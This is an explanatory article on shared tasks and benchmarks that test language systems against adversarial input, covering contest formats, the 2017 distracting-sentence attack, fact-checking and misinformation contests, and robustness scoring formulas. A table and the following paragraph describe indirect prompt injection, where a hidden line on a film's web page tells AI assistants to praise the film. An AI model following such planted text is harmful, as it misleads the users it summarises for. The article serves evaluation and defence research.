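# Shared tasks and community benchmarks that test language systems against adversarial input

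## What is a shared task, and what is an adversarial input?

A shared task is a public research contest in which organisers set a problem, supply data and fix the scoring rules, and teams submit systems or data for comparison. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, have used such contests for decades to find out which methods work. A community benchmark is a test set with fixed scoring rules that anyone can run, often with a public ranking. It serves much the same purpose as a shared task, but without an organised event.

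In 2017 some organisers set up shared tasks in which some participants build a system, such as one that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and others write input to make it fail. Later contests applied the idea to misinformation filters, detectors of AI-written text, chat models and software agents. The organisers want to learn how a system handles text its builders did not have in mind, which an ordinary ranking does not show.

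### How an ordinary contest runs

*Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks* (Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues, 2017) traces the format to 1987, when US government agencies began "evaluation campaigns" for speech processing. In a typical contest, systems first learn from training data, which consists of texts paired with the right answers. Teams then run their systems on a blind test set, whose answers the organisers withhold. The organisers mark the output against those answers, and teams can raise problems before the ranking becomes final. The format spread widely, and *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) counts 67 shared tasks at three large conferences in 2020 alone.

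In *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026), for example, teams had to recognise posts showing political or social polarisation in 22 languages. The organisers split 110,656 labelled texts into 73,681 for training, 3,687 for development (trying things out) and 33,288 for the final test. During development, each participant could submit up to 999 times and see a public leaderboard. For the final test, the organisers closed the leaderboard, allowed five submissions and counted only the last. More than 1,000 people took part, and the published results include 67 teams.

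The closed leaderboard is meant to stop entrants from working out the hidden test answers. If they could submit without limit and see the score each time, they could change one answer at a time and note whether the score rose. *StanceEval 2026* (2026), a contest on recognising the stance a text takes, excluded entries that had repeatedly probed for the test answers.

Teams that don't cheat can still focus too much on the ranking. Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) warn in *Sharing Is Caring* that competitors may tune a system to one dataset and scoring formula, so that the winning method doesn't work well even in a related contest.

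### Why a high score can mislead

Test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts. This makes the comparison between teams fair, but *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) explains that it also hides a weakness. A phrase that is rare in the training data is just as rare in the test data, so a system that ignores it loses almost no accuracy. The paper's example is negation. If one review in fifty depends on the word "not", a classifier that ignores the word can still score 98% while getting nearly all of those reviews wrong.

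Systems have improved enormously since 2017, but a system with a high score can still fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models, without attacking them, on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from visual perception, so the lower figure reflects performance on images more than on text.

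### Adversarial examples and perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone writes or alters to make a system misjudge it, though a person would still judge it correctly. The change to the original text is called the perturbation, and the system under attack is called the victim system.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early cases to 2004, when researchers showed that adversarial examples existed for the simple classifiers used in spam filters. The term appeared about a decade later, in work on image recognition. An attacker can add noise too faint to see without changing what a picture shows, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) therefore required that the altered example stay close to the original and that a human reader still accept the answer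 that counts as correct. If a reader would reject that answer, the mistake may be the attacker's rather than the system's.

*Build It, Break It, The Language Edition*, the web page for a 2017 contest on film reviews, illustrates the idea with two sentences:

- "I love this movie!"
- "I'm mad for this movie!"

Both sentences are favourable, but a simple classifier may treat "mad" as a sign of anger and mark the second one unfavourable. The organisers contrast this pair with one that swaps "horrible" for "wonderful" in a sentence about the actors. The swap reverses the meaning, but even a crude system would probably detect that change, so the pair is a weak test.

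Perturbations come in several sizes. The examples below mostly start from another sentence on the contest page, "The acting is superb."

| Level | Perturbation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Two letters change places | "The acting is suprebly done" in place of "superbly done" |
| Word | A synonym replaces a word | "The acting is terrific." |
| Sentence | A paraphrase replaces the whole | "You will not see better acting this year." |
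| Document | Someone plants an instruction | A film's web page contains a line, too small for visitors to notice, telling AI assistants to praise the film in any summary |

Each level has a trade-off. Character changes leave the text looking much the same to a human reader (*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, 2025), but spell-checkers catch them easily (*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, 2023). Paraphrases look natural but are more likely to change the meaning. Attackers can also mix levels. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a contest entry, lists typos, synonyms, neutral extra words and paraphrases as changes an attack could combine.

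The other perturbations push a system towards a wrong judgement about a text, whereas the planted instruction redirects a system that follows instructions. The system may treat the planted line as though it came from the user. NIST lists this as indirect prompt injection, and it now has its own public contests. The problem hardly arose in 2017, because a classifier that can output only "favourable" or "unfavourable" takes no instructions.

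### What the attacker can see

Any result about resistance to attack depends on what the attacker knew and could do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's inner workings. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send the model input and see its output. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. For example, the attacker might know the model's design but not its learned values. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) divide attacks on text models into finer categories in *Learning to Attack*.

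An attacker with full access to a system can compute the gradient, which measures how small changes in the input would change the output and so shows directly which words matter most. Outsiders rarely have such access to a commercial system, though organisers may still grant it to test the worst case.

An attacker who sees only scores has to search. Suppose a classifier rates a review 95% likely to be favourable. The attacker replaces one word, sends the new version and sees 80%. That replacement helped, so it stays, and the attacker tries another word, until the rating drops below half and the label flips. Zang and colleagues turn this into a formula. If *P(y|x)* is the score that the victim gives to the correct label *y* for the original text *x*, and *x′* is the altered text, the value of a replacement is

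*P(y|x) − P(y|x′)*.

Their program learns from these values which words to replace and with what.

The search is harder when the attacker sees only final answers, because a replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence from 95% to 55% looks the same as one that does nothing. Zang and colleagues get round this by training their program on a substitute model whose scores they can see, then using what it has learned against the real target. This relies on transfer, which means that an adversarial example that defeats one model often defeats another.

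Finally, there are blind attacks, in which the attacker gets no feedback at all. Zang and colleagues consider most of them weak.

The number of queries, or requests to the victim system, also matters, because an attack that works with unlimited queries may be of little use to someone limited to ten. One score-based method that Zang and colleagues cite needed more than 2,000 queries on average for a single adversarial example, which they regard as impractical against a real service. NIST reports that newer methods, across all kinds of data, typically need fewer than 1,000.

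### Attacks, noise and rare language

The contests test three different things, and it is easy to run them together.

One kind of adversarial input is a deliberate attack. People who post hateful messages have a reason to disguise them from a filter, and they can keep trying until something gets through. Chang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing*, conclude that such a filter has to withstand any alteration its opponents might choose, so it should not be judged by its average performance.

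Accidental noise includes typing errors, missing punctuation and badly scanned pages. An attacker looks for the word that matters to the system's output, which a random typo will usually miss. A system may therefore handle ordinary misspellings well and still fail on a few deliberately chosen ones.

Language can be rare without being an attack or a mistake. For example, a reviewer might write "I'm mad for this movie!", which is good English, with no intention of fooling a classifier. Ettinger and colleagues mainly wanted sentences like this, which seldom appear in training data but which a reasonable system should handle.

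Language systems can also cause harm without an attacker. Chang and colleagues recall a 2017 case in which Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic post saying "Good morning" into a Hebrew phrase meaning "Attack them". Israeli police arrested the man who had posted it and held him for several hours.

The same sentence can appear in any of these tests, but the tests differ in how they obtain their sentences, and this limits what a failure rate can mean. If breakers defeat a classifier with a third of their sentences, that does not mean it gets a third of ordinary reviews wrong, because the breakers looked for sentences it would misclassify.

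### The distracting-sentence test of 2017

Jia and Liang gave an early and influential demonstration using SQuAD, a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question, the system must pick out the words in the paragraph that answer it. According to one paragraph, the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked who was 38 in that game, a leading system correctly answered Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

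A program produced such sentences by altering the question so that it asked about something else, inventing an answer of the right type, and joining the two into a statement. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, the result was "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

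Across sixteen published systems, the average score fell from 75% to 36%. (The score is F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one.) On four of the systems the researchers also varied what the attacker could see and add:

| Text added to the paragraph | What the attacker sees | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| One approved sentence, picked at random | Nothing | 43% |
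| The most damaging of up to five approved sentences | Answers, with a few queries | 31% |
| Ten common words, found by search | Scores, with up to thousands of queries | 46% |
| Ten words, some from the question, found by search | Scores, with up to thousands of queries | 7% |

More access helped the attacker, but access does not fully explain the harm. The search restricted to common words had as much access as the most damaging attack, yet it did less harm than a random sentence chosen without any access. Words borrowed from the question seem to have caused much of the harm. This fits Jia and Liang's diagnosis that the systems could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares its vocabulary.

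People had much less trouble. Their score fell from 92.6% to 89.2% with the random sentence and to 79.5% with the most damaging one. The 79.5% figure takes the worst result from up to five versions of each question, which gives people more chances to make an ordinary mistake. When people went wrong, they took their answer from the added sentence in 27% of cases, compared with 97% for the systems.

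An obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training a system on adversarial examples so that it resists similar ones. Jia and Liang tried it on one system, and its score under attack rose from 35% to 70%. They then moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different false answers. The retrained system scored only 39%, compared with 34% without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the familiar false answers. NIST still counts adversarial training among the most promising defences, but notes that it is expensive and usually makes a system somewhat less accurate on ordinary input.

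All sixteen systems predate today's large language models, so their scores are out of date. The problem with the remedy applies more generally, because a defence can work against the attack used in the test but little else.

### A format from software security

Jia and Liang wrote both the attack and the test. The idea of setting teams against each other came from a programming contest at the University of Maryland. Its organisers, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, noted in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) that security contests rewarded people for breaking software, while programming contests mostly ignored security. Neither showed who could write a secure program.

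Their contest had three phases of about two weeks each. Builders wrote a program to a published specification, such as one for a bank and a cash machine that exchange messages safely. Breakers then studied the source code and submitted test cases that exposed faults. Finally, builders repaired their programs, and if one repair fixed several test cases, those counted as one fault. A security flaw was worth four times as much as an ordinary error. Breakers who found the same fault split the points, which gave them a reason to look for obscure ones.

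Much of the judging was automatic. The organisers had a correct reference program, and a test case for an ordinary error counted only if the reference program passed it and the builder's program failed. In the spring 2015 contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases, and the software rejected 15,314 of them. In a longer *Build It, Break It, Fix It* paper, Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) covered three contests with 156 teams in all and found that breakers who had also built a qualifying program discovered more security flaws than those who had not.

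Ettinger and colleagues adapted the format for language in 2017, keeping the building and breaking stages but leaving out the repairs. They could not keep the reference program, because no software can settle whether a sentence like "I'm mad for this movie!" is favourable. People have to decide the right answer instead.

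## How are these contests organised?

These contests have five main formats, which differ in who attacks, who supplies the system under attack and what participants submit.

| Format | Who attacks | Who defends | What participants submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and break | Breaker teams | Builder teams | Systems and test texts |
| Attack a fixed victim | Participating teams | Organisers | Altered texts |
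| Defend against hidden changes | Organisers | Participating teams | Systems |
| Write questions live | People typing to a model | Organisers | Questions with their answers |
| Open public contest with prizes | Anyone who signs up | Organisers or companies | Successful attacks |

A build-and-break contest, such as the 2017 one on film reviews, shows how entries on both sides perform against each other. The results depend on who enters, since a system may survive only because the breakers were weak. Some organisers add a repair round, which shows whether builders can fix a weakness once they know about it.

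When every team attacks the same system, the organisers can compare attacks fairly. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab* (Barrón-Cedeño, Alam et al., 2024) describes a task in which teams altered texts to get them past misinformation classifiers. Two classifiers were available throughout, but the organisers released a third, adversarially trained one only in the test phase. An attack tuned too closely to the first two would probably do badly on the third. A contest with fixed targets reveals little about how good a defence someone else could build.

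Organisers can also act as the attackers, while the teams build the defences. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026), from a long-running series of contests on text forensics, describes a task on watermarks, which are inconspicuous marks that identify a text. Teams submit software that adds a watermark, the organisers alter the text in ways they have not announced, and the software then has to find the watermark again. All the defences face the same test, but a good score only shows that a defence can withstand the alterations the organisers thought of.

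In the DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), people wrote questions about a passage while a model tried to answer them. They could practise on the model as often as they liked from a test account, but only their first 100 official questions counted, and they could not withdraw any. People find weaknesses quickly this way, though a question that fools one model may be easy for another. In a separate track, each team submitted 10,000 training examples, and the organisers trained the same type of model on each set so that only the data differed.

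Open contests with prizes usually let the public attack chat models or agents. They can attract a much wider range of attackers than a research workshop, but the number of successful attacks depends on how many people try and for how long.

### One contest, step by step

A 2019 contest on fact-checking had all the stages, including repairs. Systems had to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, explain how it ran:

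1. Builders trained their systems on labelled claims that the organisers had released for an earlier contest.
2. Builders submitted working software. Three new systems qualified, and the organisers added the four best from the earlier contest and a simple baseline, which gave breakers eight targets.
3. Each breaker team prepared up to 1,000 new claims, divided equally among the three possible answers. Twice a day, it could send 50 trial claims to a website that ran all eight systems and returned their scores.
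4. The organisers checked every claim for grammar, for the right label and for compliance with the guidelines.
5. The organisers gave half of the claims to "fixers", who could use them to improve a system, and kept the other half for a blind test.
6. The organisers scored builders on how well their systems coped and breakers on the errors they caused, with a deduction for faulty claims.
7. Teams described their methods, mostly in papers, and the organisers published an overview at a workshop.

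A contest can take most of a year. According to PAN's calendar (2026), the organisers released training data on 31 January, accepted software until 7 May and held the conference in late September. Participants had three weeks after the software deadline to write a paper, which then went through peer review.

Contests differ most in how much help breakers get. In 2019 they could test up to 100 claims a day, which is far too few for an automated search that needs a thousand queries per example. In 2017 they could not run any tests. They saw the builders' predictions on one set of sentences and had to guess which changes to another set would make the systems fail. Failure rates from the two contests would therefore not be comparable even if the subjects were the same.

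Checking the labels takes a lot of work, which organisers have tried to reduce. In 2017 the breakers supplied the right answers themselves. Ettinger and colleagues later found some of these answers questionable and recommended an outside check, perhaps only for examples that another participant disputes. The DADC organisers had an expert check the official questions. Each question needed exactly one valid answer in the passage, and questions such as "What is the third word?" did not count. For the CheckThat! task, the organisers combined an automatic measure with human judgements.

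Participants can also check each other's data. Potthast, Gollub and colleagues (2019), in *TIRA Integrated Research Architecture*, tried this in a contest where teams submitted collections of plagiarised text. Some collections contained thousands of cases, others were in languages that no other reviewer could read, and some reviewers apparently lacked the motivation to review usefully.

Mistakes can also occur during scoring. A calculation error in a 2025 contest on detecting AI-written text made every detector look significantly worse. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) corrected it in their *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, but an earlier summary still contains the wrong scores.

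### Why organisers ask for the software itself

In most shared tasks, teams send in only a file of their system's predictions. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2015) explains that organisers like this method because it needs very little administration. It has several drawbacks:

- Participants see the test texts, even though the answers stay hidden. Potthast and colleagues call this "half-blind". A team can adjust its system to those texts, or cheat by working out the answers by hand.
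- Nobody else can rerun the system. Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues (2023), in *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform*, cite a check on seven archived search systems after four years. One still worked as its developers had left it, and two more worked after manual repairs.
- Published test texts may end up in the training data of later language models, which would then do well for the wrong reason.

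Adversarial contests need working systems, because a file of predictions covers only texts that already exist and each attack creates new ones. The 2017 organisers considered asking for code but decided to let builders run their own systems, so builders had to run them twice, once before the attacks and once after.

TIRA, a platform that German universities have developed since 2012, deals with this by collecting the software. A team packs its program and everything it needs into a container, a sealed package that runs the same way on any suitable computer. The platform then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection, where the program can read the test data but not change it. Earlier versions of TIRA used virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers. In the version that Potthast and colleagues describe, TIRA runs a copy of the team's virtual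 machine, saves the output and then deletes or resets the copy. The output stays hidden from the team until an organiser has looked at it, because a dishonest program could print the test data instead of its answers.

The watermarking task requires each run to be isolated, so TIRA keeps nothing from one run to the next. Otherwise, a program could store the original text when it adds the watermark and later recognise the altered version without finding any watermark.

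Organisers can also use stored programs in later contests. By 2016, PAN had 44 programs from three years of contests on identifying who wrote a text. It then held a contest in which teams had to disguise an author's style from all 44. A small research group could hardly have assembled that many programs alone.

The drawback is that somebody has to get the software running. At a 2013 event, Potthast and colleagues exchanged 1,493 emails with participants to get 58 programs to work, and 39 of the 46 teams had at least one error. TIRA now lets participants test their programs on training data without an organiser's help. The platform can still cause delays. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) shows that a deadline moved by three days because of server trouble.

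A sandbox without internet access also rules out commercial models that run only on a company's servers, unless the organisers allow a connection, so sealed software isn't always the better choice. A 2026 PAN task on judging the written reasoning of AI models accepts plain output files so that teams can use any hardware or online model, although the organisers give up some control over the test.

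### Many register, few take part

| Contest | Registered teams | Teams that took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2023, two tasks on TIRA | 170 | 71 | 42% |
| CheckThat! 2024, all six tasks | 130 | 46 | 35% |
| ELOQUENT 2025, breakers | 49 | 5 | 10% |
| ELOQUENT 2024, breakers | 35 | 3 | 9% |
| WSDM Cup 2017, vandalism detection | 95 | 5 | 5% |

Registration is free, so it is normal for some teams to drop out. The CheckThat! figure covers the whole event, including a task on heroes and villains in memes that nobody entered, so it does not show how many teams tried the adversarial task.

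ELOQUENT is a set of contests on generative language models. Its breakers produce AI-written text, and PAN's builders try to detect it. *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) reports 30 detectors but entries from only three breaker teams. The following year there were 24 builder teams and five breaker teams. A detector that does well against so few opponents may still be easy to fool. The organisers partly made up for this by adding disguised texts of their own.

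The earlier contests also had few participants. In 2017, two outside teams built systems for film reviews and four tried to break them, with one university taking part on both sides. The other task, answering questions about who did what in a sentence, drew no outside builders and only one breaker team, so the organisers wrote a system themselves and focused their analysis on the film reviews. The 2019 contest had three qualifying breaker teams and one fixer, which based its repairs on its own attacks. This is too little evidence to judge how well builders in general can repair their systems.

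Ettinger and colleagues give two main reasons for the low turnout in 2017. The timetable was short, especially for builders, who had to run their systems twice, and people may not want to submit work for others to break. Ettinger and colleagues suggest a longer timetable, anonymous entries and adding a breaking phase to an existing shared task. The 2019 organisers did something similar to the last suggestion by reusing an established dataset and its best systems, which guaranteed that breakers would have targets.

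The ELOQUENT organisers are considering a contest that stays open all year, so that teams can submit when they are ready. ELOQUENT also offers its tasks to teachers as class assignments and to students as diploma projects.

Teams also drop out of contests without breakers, as they did in the WSDM Cup. They had to process gigabytes of data as it arrived, on a remote machine, and the organisers' baseline was hard to beat. Only two teams finished by the original deadline. The organisers then accepted entries for eight more days, and some participants complained that this was unfair. In a companion task that also required teams to submit software, 21 of 51 teams succeeded, so Potthast and colleagues doubt that this requirement was the main obstacle.

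They also report that PAN lost no participants when it switched fully to software submissions in 2013. Entries rose from 48 to 58 that year, but fell to 34 by 2017, even though registrations grew from 110 to 191 between 2013 and 2017. The tasks also changed over those years, so we can't tell from these figures whether the software requirement deters people.

### Who runs and pays for the contests

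Most of the organisers are university researchers. PAN, ELOQUENT and CheckThat! are labs, or groups of shared tasks, at CLEF, a European conference. The 2017, 2019 and 2022 contests took place at computational linguistics workshops, mostly alongside conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its regional branches.

Public money pays for much of the work. The US National Science Foundation supported the 2017 contest, and the European Commission and the German Research Foundation support PAN. *Continuous Integration for Reproducible Shared Tasks with TIRA.io* (Fröbe et al., 2023) lists the same EU grant, for a project on open web search, as a source of funding for the current version of TIRA.

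Companies mostly appear as organisers or sponsors. Amazon staff helped run the 2019 contest, and employees of Silo AI, Nebius AI and Toloka AI co-wrote the reports on AI-text detection. Adobe sponsored the cash prizes at the WSDM Cup. Company entrants are harder to find, but VTeX, a firm in Vilnius, took part as a breaker in 2017. It used neural networks to rewrite film reviews and picked 100 of the results by hand. It sent the organisers a short description of its method instead of a paper.

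## How is robustness scored?

An ordinary contest can rank systems by accuracy, the share of answers they get right. When people alter the test texts, organisers also have to consider how much each text changed, whether its official answer is still correct and how many attempts the attacker needed. No formula covers all of this, and the same entry can rank first or last depending on the formula.

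### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

Accuracy under attack is the share of texts that a system still gets right after an attacker has altered them. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that change the system's output as the attacker wanted.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 reviews right, and an attacker targets those 90 and makes the classifier get 60 of them wrong. Accuracy under attack is 30%, and the attack success rate is 60 ÷ 90, or 67%. If a weaker classifier gets 40 reviews right and the attacker succeeds on 10 of them, its accuracy under attack is also 30%, but the attack success rate is 25%. It is therefore best to report both figures, along with the accuracy before the attack.

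Neither figure measures how much the attack changed the text. An attacker could replace a favourable review with an unfavourable one and count the new verdict as a success. Researchers usually limit how much an attacker may change to prevent this. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, object that nobody knows where to set the limit, such as how many words someone can swap in a news article before it loses its credibility.

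The results also depend on what counts as success. In an untargeted attack, any changed decision counts, even if the system was wrong before and is now right. In their targeted version, Przybyła and colleagues count only misleading texts that the classifier had caught and now lets through. This can make a system look stronger or weaker. Against one classifier, the best attack on rumour detection scored 0.20 untargeted and 0.39 targeted, while on fact-checking the best score fell from 0.53 to 0.41. (These are BODEGA scores, explained below.)

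### The 2017 breaker score

In the 2017 contest on film reviews, breakers submitted pairs of sentences, each made up of an original and an altered version. A pair "breaks" a system if the system gets one sentence right and the other wrong. Ettinger and colleagues scored each breaker team as follows:

*breaker score = average over systems of (accuracy × share of pairs that break the system)*

Accuracy here means the system's accuracy on ordinary sentences, so breaking a good system earns more points than breaking a poor one. If 30% of a team's pairs break a system with 80% accuracy, and 50% break a system with 60% accuracy, multiplying each system's accuracy by the share of pairs that broke it gives 0.24 and 0.30. The team's score is the average of the two, 0.27, which differs from the systems' average failure rate of 40%.

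The formula's weakness is that a system that gets both sentences wrong does not count as broken. A classifier that always answers "favourable" would break on every pair with opposite labels and on no pair with matching labels, so its result would depend entirely on the mix of pairs. The formula also assumes that the breakers' own labels are correct.

For builders, the organisers reported both the share of pairs that broke each system and an average F1 score. In classification, F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, with recall, the share of deserving items that the system flags:

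*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

A system with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 72%. F1 ignores the items that a system correctly leaves unflagged. Among the six builders' systems, a simple baseline ranked first on F1 but fourth on broken pairs.

### Potency and resilience

The 2019 fact-checking contest brought label validity into the score. It used two measures from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. Potency rates an attack set:

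*potency = valid rate × average over systems of (1 − system's score)*

The valid rate is the share of claims that pass the organisers' checks. The system's score is its FEVER score, the share of claims for which it gives the right verdict and, where the verdict needs evidence, the right evidence.

One attack set in the contest had a valid rate of 84.81% and a potency of 66.83%. Dividing the potency by the valid rate gives 0.788, the average amount by which the eight systems fell short of a perfect score of 1. They therefore averaged about 21% on that set. The same systems averaged 58% on the ordinary test, based on the scores that Thorne and colleagues list.

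Weighting by validity can overturn a ranking, as Thorne and colleagues found when they compared several attacks on six systems:

| Claims | Average shortfall | Valid rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered by hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unaltered | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Paraphrased by a program | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

The paraphrases caused the most errors, but two thirds of the paraphrases were faulty, and their potency was about half that of unaltered claims.

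One weakness of potency is that it measures the drop from a perfect score rather than from the systems' usual performance, so it includes mistakes they would have made anyway. The hand-written rules scored only 13 points higher in potency than unaltered claims.

The potency formula also relies on valid and faulty claims causing errors at the same rate. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are valid, and the systems fail on 40 of those and on all 20 faulty ones. The error rate is 60%, so potency is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, although only 40% of the claims were valid and caused errors.

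Resilience rates a system. It is the system's average score over all the attack sets, with more weight for those that have a higher valid rate:

*resilience = sum of (valid rate × system's score) ÷ sum of valid rates*

Resilience is a system's average score across test sets, weighted by the share of each set that is valid. A system that scores 40% on a set that is 90% valid and 80% on a set that is 30% valid has a resilience of (0.36 + 0.24) ÷ 1.2, or 50%. Its unweighted average is 60%.

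A system's resilience score depends on the attacks used against it. For example, the system from a team called Papelo scored 59% in the earlier study and 37% in the contest.

### The BODEGA score

Potency relies on people to check the claims, which is expensive when attackers produce thousands of texts. BODEGA, the benchmark that Przybyła and colleagues built for attacks on misinformation classifiers, estimates automatically how well an altered text preserves the original. Each attack gets a score between 0 and 1:

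*BODEGA score = changed decision × meaning similarity × character similarity*

The first term is 1 if the classifier's decision changes and 0 if it does not. For example, if the two similarities were 0.82 and 0.97, a successful attack would score 1 × 0.82 × 0.97, or about 0.80. A failed attack scores 0, however well it preserves the text. An attack method's overall score is its average over all the texts it tried to alter.

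The meaning similarity score comes from BLEURT, a language model designed to judge machine-generated text, such as translations, by rating how closely one sentence matches another in meaning. Replacing a word with a close synonym should lower the rating only a little, and less than replacing it with an unrelated word. For longer texts, the BODEGA software splits the original and altered versions into sentences, pairs the most similar ones and averages their ratings.

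Character similarity comes from edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character additions, removals and replacements that turns one text into the other:

*character similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text*

Both similarities can be high even when an attack reverses the meaning. In one example from the benchmark, a classifier had to compare the claim "Hannah and Her Sisters is an American 1986 film" with evidence from Wikipedia that supported it. The attack changed 1986 to 1987 in the claim and left the evidence alone. This changed one of the claim's 47 characters, so the claim's character similarity is 1 − 1/47, or about 0.98. The similarity of the whole text is even higher because it includes the unchanged evidence.

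The attack has made a true claim false. A classifier that accepts the original claim and rejects the altered one is right both times, yet the attack counts as a success.

BLEURT should in principle detect such reversals, because its training included contradictions. In fact-checking, however, the software scores the claim and the evidence separately and then averages the two scores, which weakens the penalty. If the altered claim scores 0.7 and the unchanged evidence scores 1, the meaning similarity is still 0.85.

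When Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of the highest-scoring attacks by one method, they found that 14 had changed the meaning so much that the original label might no longer apply. The problem was much worse in the CheckThat! contest, which used the same score. The top-scoring entry preserved the meaning in only 11% of the fact-checking examples that people checked, compared with 99% for the lowest-scoring entry (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*).

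The character term penalises good paraphrases. A rewrite with a meaning similarity of 0.9 and a character similarity of 0.4 scores only 0.36, even if readers think it means the same as the original. Edit distance also doesn't measure how strange a text looks. Replacing a letter with a homoglyph, a character that looks almost the same, adds as much distance as replacing it with an obviously wrong letter.

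Finally, the average does not always show how often an attack works. On biased news articles, one method changed 60% of decisions and another changed 79%, but they scored 0.36 and 0.37 because the second method preserved the meaning less well. The benchmark therefore also reports each term separately.

### Catching machine text at a fixed false positive rate

Detectors of AI-written text can miss a machine-written text or wrongly flag a human-written one. Accuracy combines both kinds of mistake, which is misleading when one type of text is much more common. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that had this problem because its data contained roughly 40 machine-written texts for every human-written one.

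Imagine 4,000 machine texts and 100 human texts:

| Detector | Machine texts caught | Human texts cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 4,000 | 0 | 97.6% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 3,800 | 95 | 95.0% |

The detector that flags everything is useless, but it has the higher accuracy.

Dugan and colleagues fix the false positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly flagged, at 5% and measure how much machine text each detector catches. A detector scores every text and flags those above a threshold. The organisers' program starts the threshold at the average score of the human texts and adjusts it in steps until about 5% of them score above it. If 870 of 1,000 machine texts score above that threshold, the result is 87%.

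The program sets a separate threshold for each of eight kinds of text, such as news, recipes and poetry. The test set has 200 human texts of each kind, so only about ten of them lie above each threshold, and a different sample could move the threshold noticeably. A school or publisher would also have to choose its threshold without seeing the scores of the human texts it checks.

A 5% false positive rate may be too high in practice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 student essays are machine-written, and a detector catches 49 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 950, or about 48 essays, so nearly half of the students it flags have done nothing wrong.

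### Credit for declining to answer

Sometimes it is better for a detector to give no verdict than to accuse someone wrongly. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, devised C@1 for question-answering systems that may leave questions blank:

*C@1 = (correct answers + unanswered × correct answers ÷ total) ÷ total*

C@1 gives each unanswered item partial credit equal to the system's share of correct answers out of all items. A system with 80 correct answers, 10 wrong and 10 blank scores (80 + 10 × 0.8) ÷ 100, or 88%. If it had guessed on the ten blank items and got half of them right, it would have scored 85%.

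In one contest with 500 questions, two systems gave 237 and 236 correct answers, so their accuracy was almost identical. The first left 107 questions blank and gave 156 wrong answers, while the second answered everything and got 264 wrong. C@1 was 0.58 for the first and 0.47 for the second.

Peñas and Rodrigo considered giving half a point for every blank but thought this unfair, because a system would earn the same credit for a blank however badly it did on the questions it answered. They also rejected measuring accuracy on the answered questions alone, because a system could score 100% by answering one easy question and leaving the rest blank.

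C@1 can still reward too much caution. Suppose a detector gets 88 of 90 easy texts right and has an 80% chance of being right on each of ten hard ones. If it answers all ten, its expected score is 96%. If it declines all ten, it scores 96.8%, even though it would have got eight of them right on average. C@1 also penalizes labelling a human text as machine-written and missing a machine-written text equally.

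The measure is still in use. In PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, detectors give each text a score from 0 to 1, and exactly 0.5 counts as declining to answer. The final score is the average of C@1, F1 and three other measures:

| Measure | How it works | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | The chance that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human text | The right order in 90 of 100 pairs gives 0.90 | It takes in every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use |
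| Brier | One minus the average squared gap between the score and the truth | A score of 0.9 for a human text gives 1 − 0.81, or 0.19 | A detector can put every text in the right order and still do badly |
| F0.5u | Like F1, but precision counts for more and a non-answer counts as a miss | 90% precision and 60% recall give 82% | It gives no credit for sensible caution |

The final average therefore includes one measure that rewards declining and another that penalises it.

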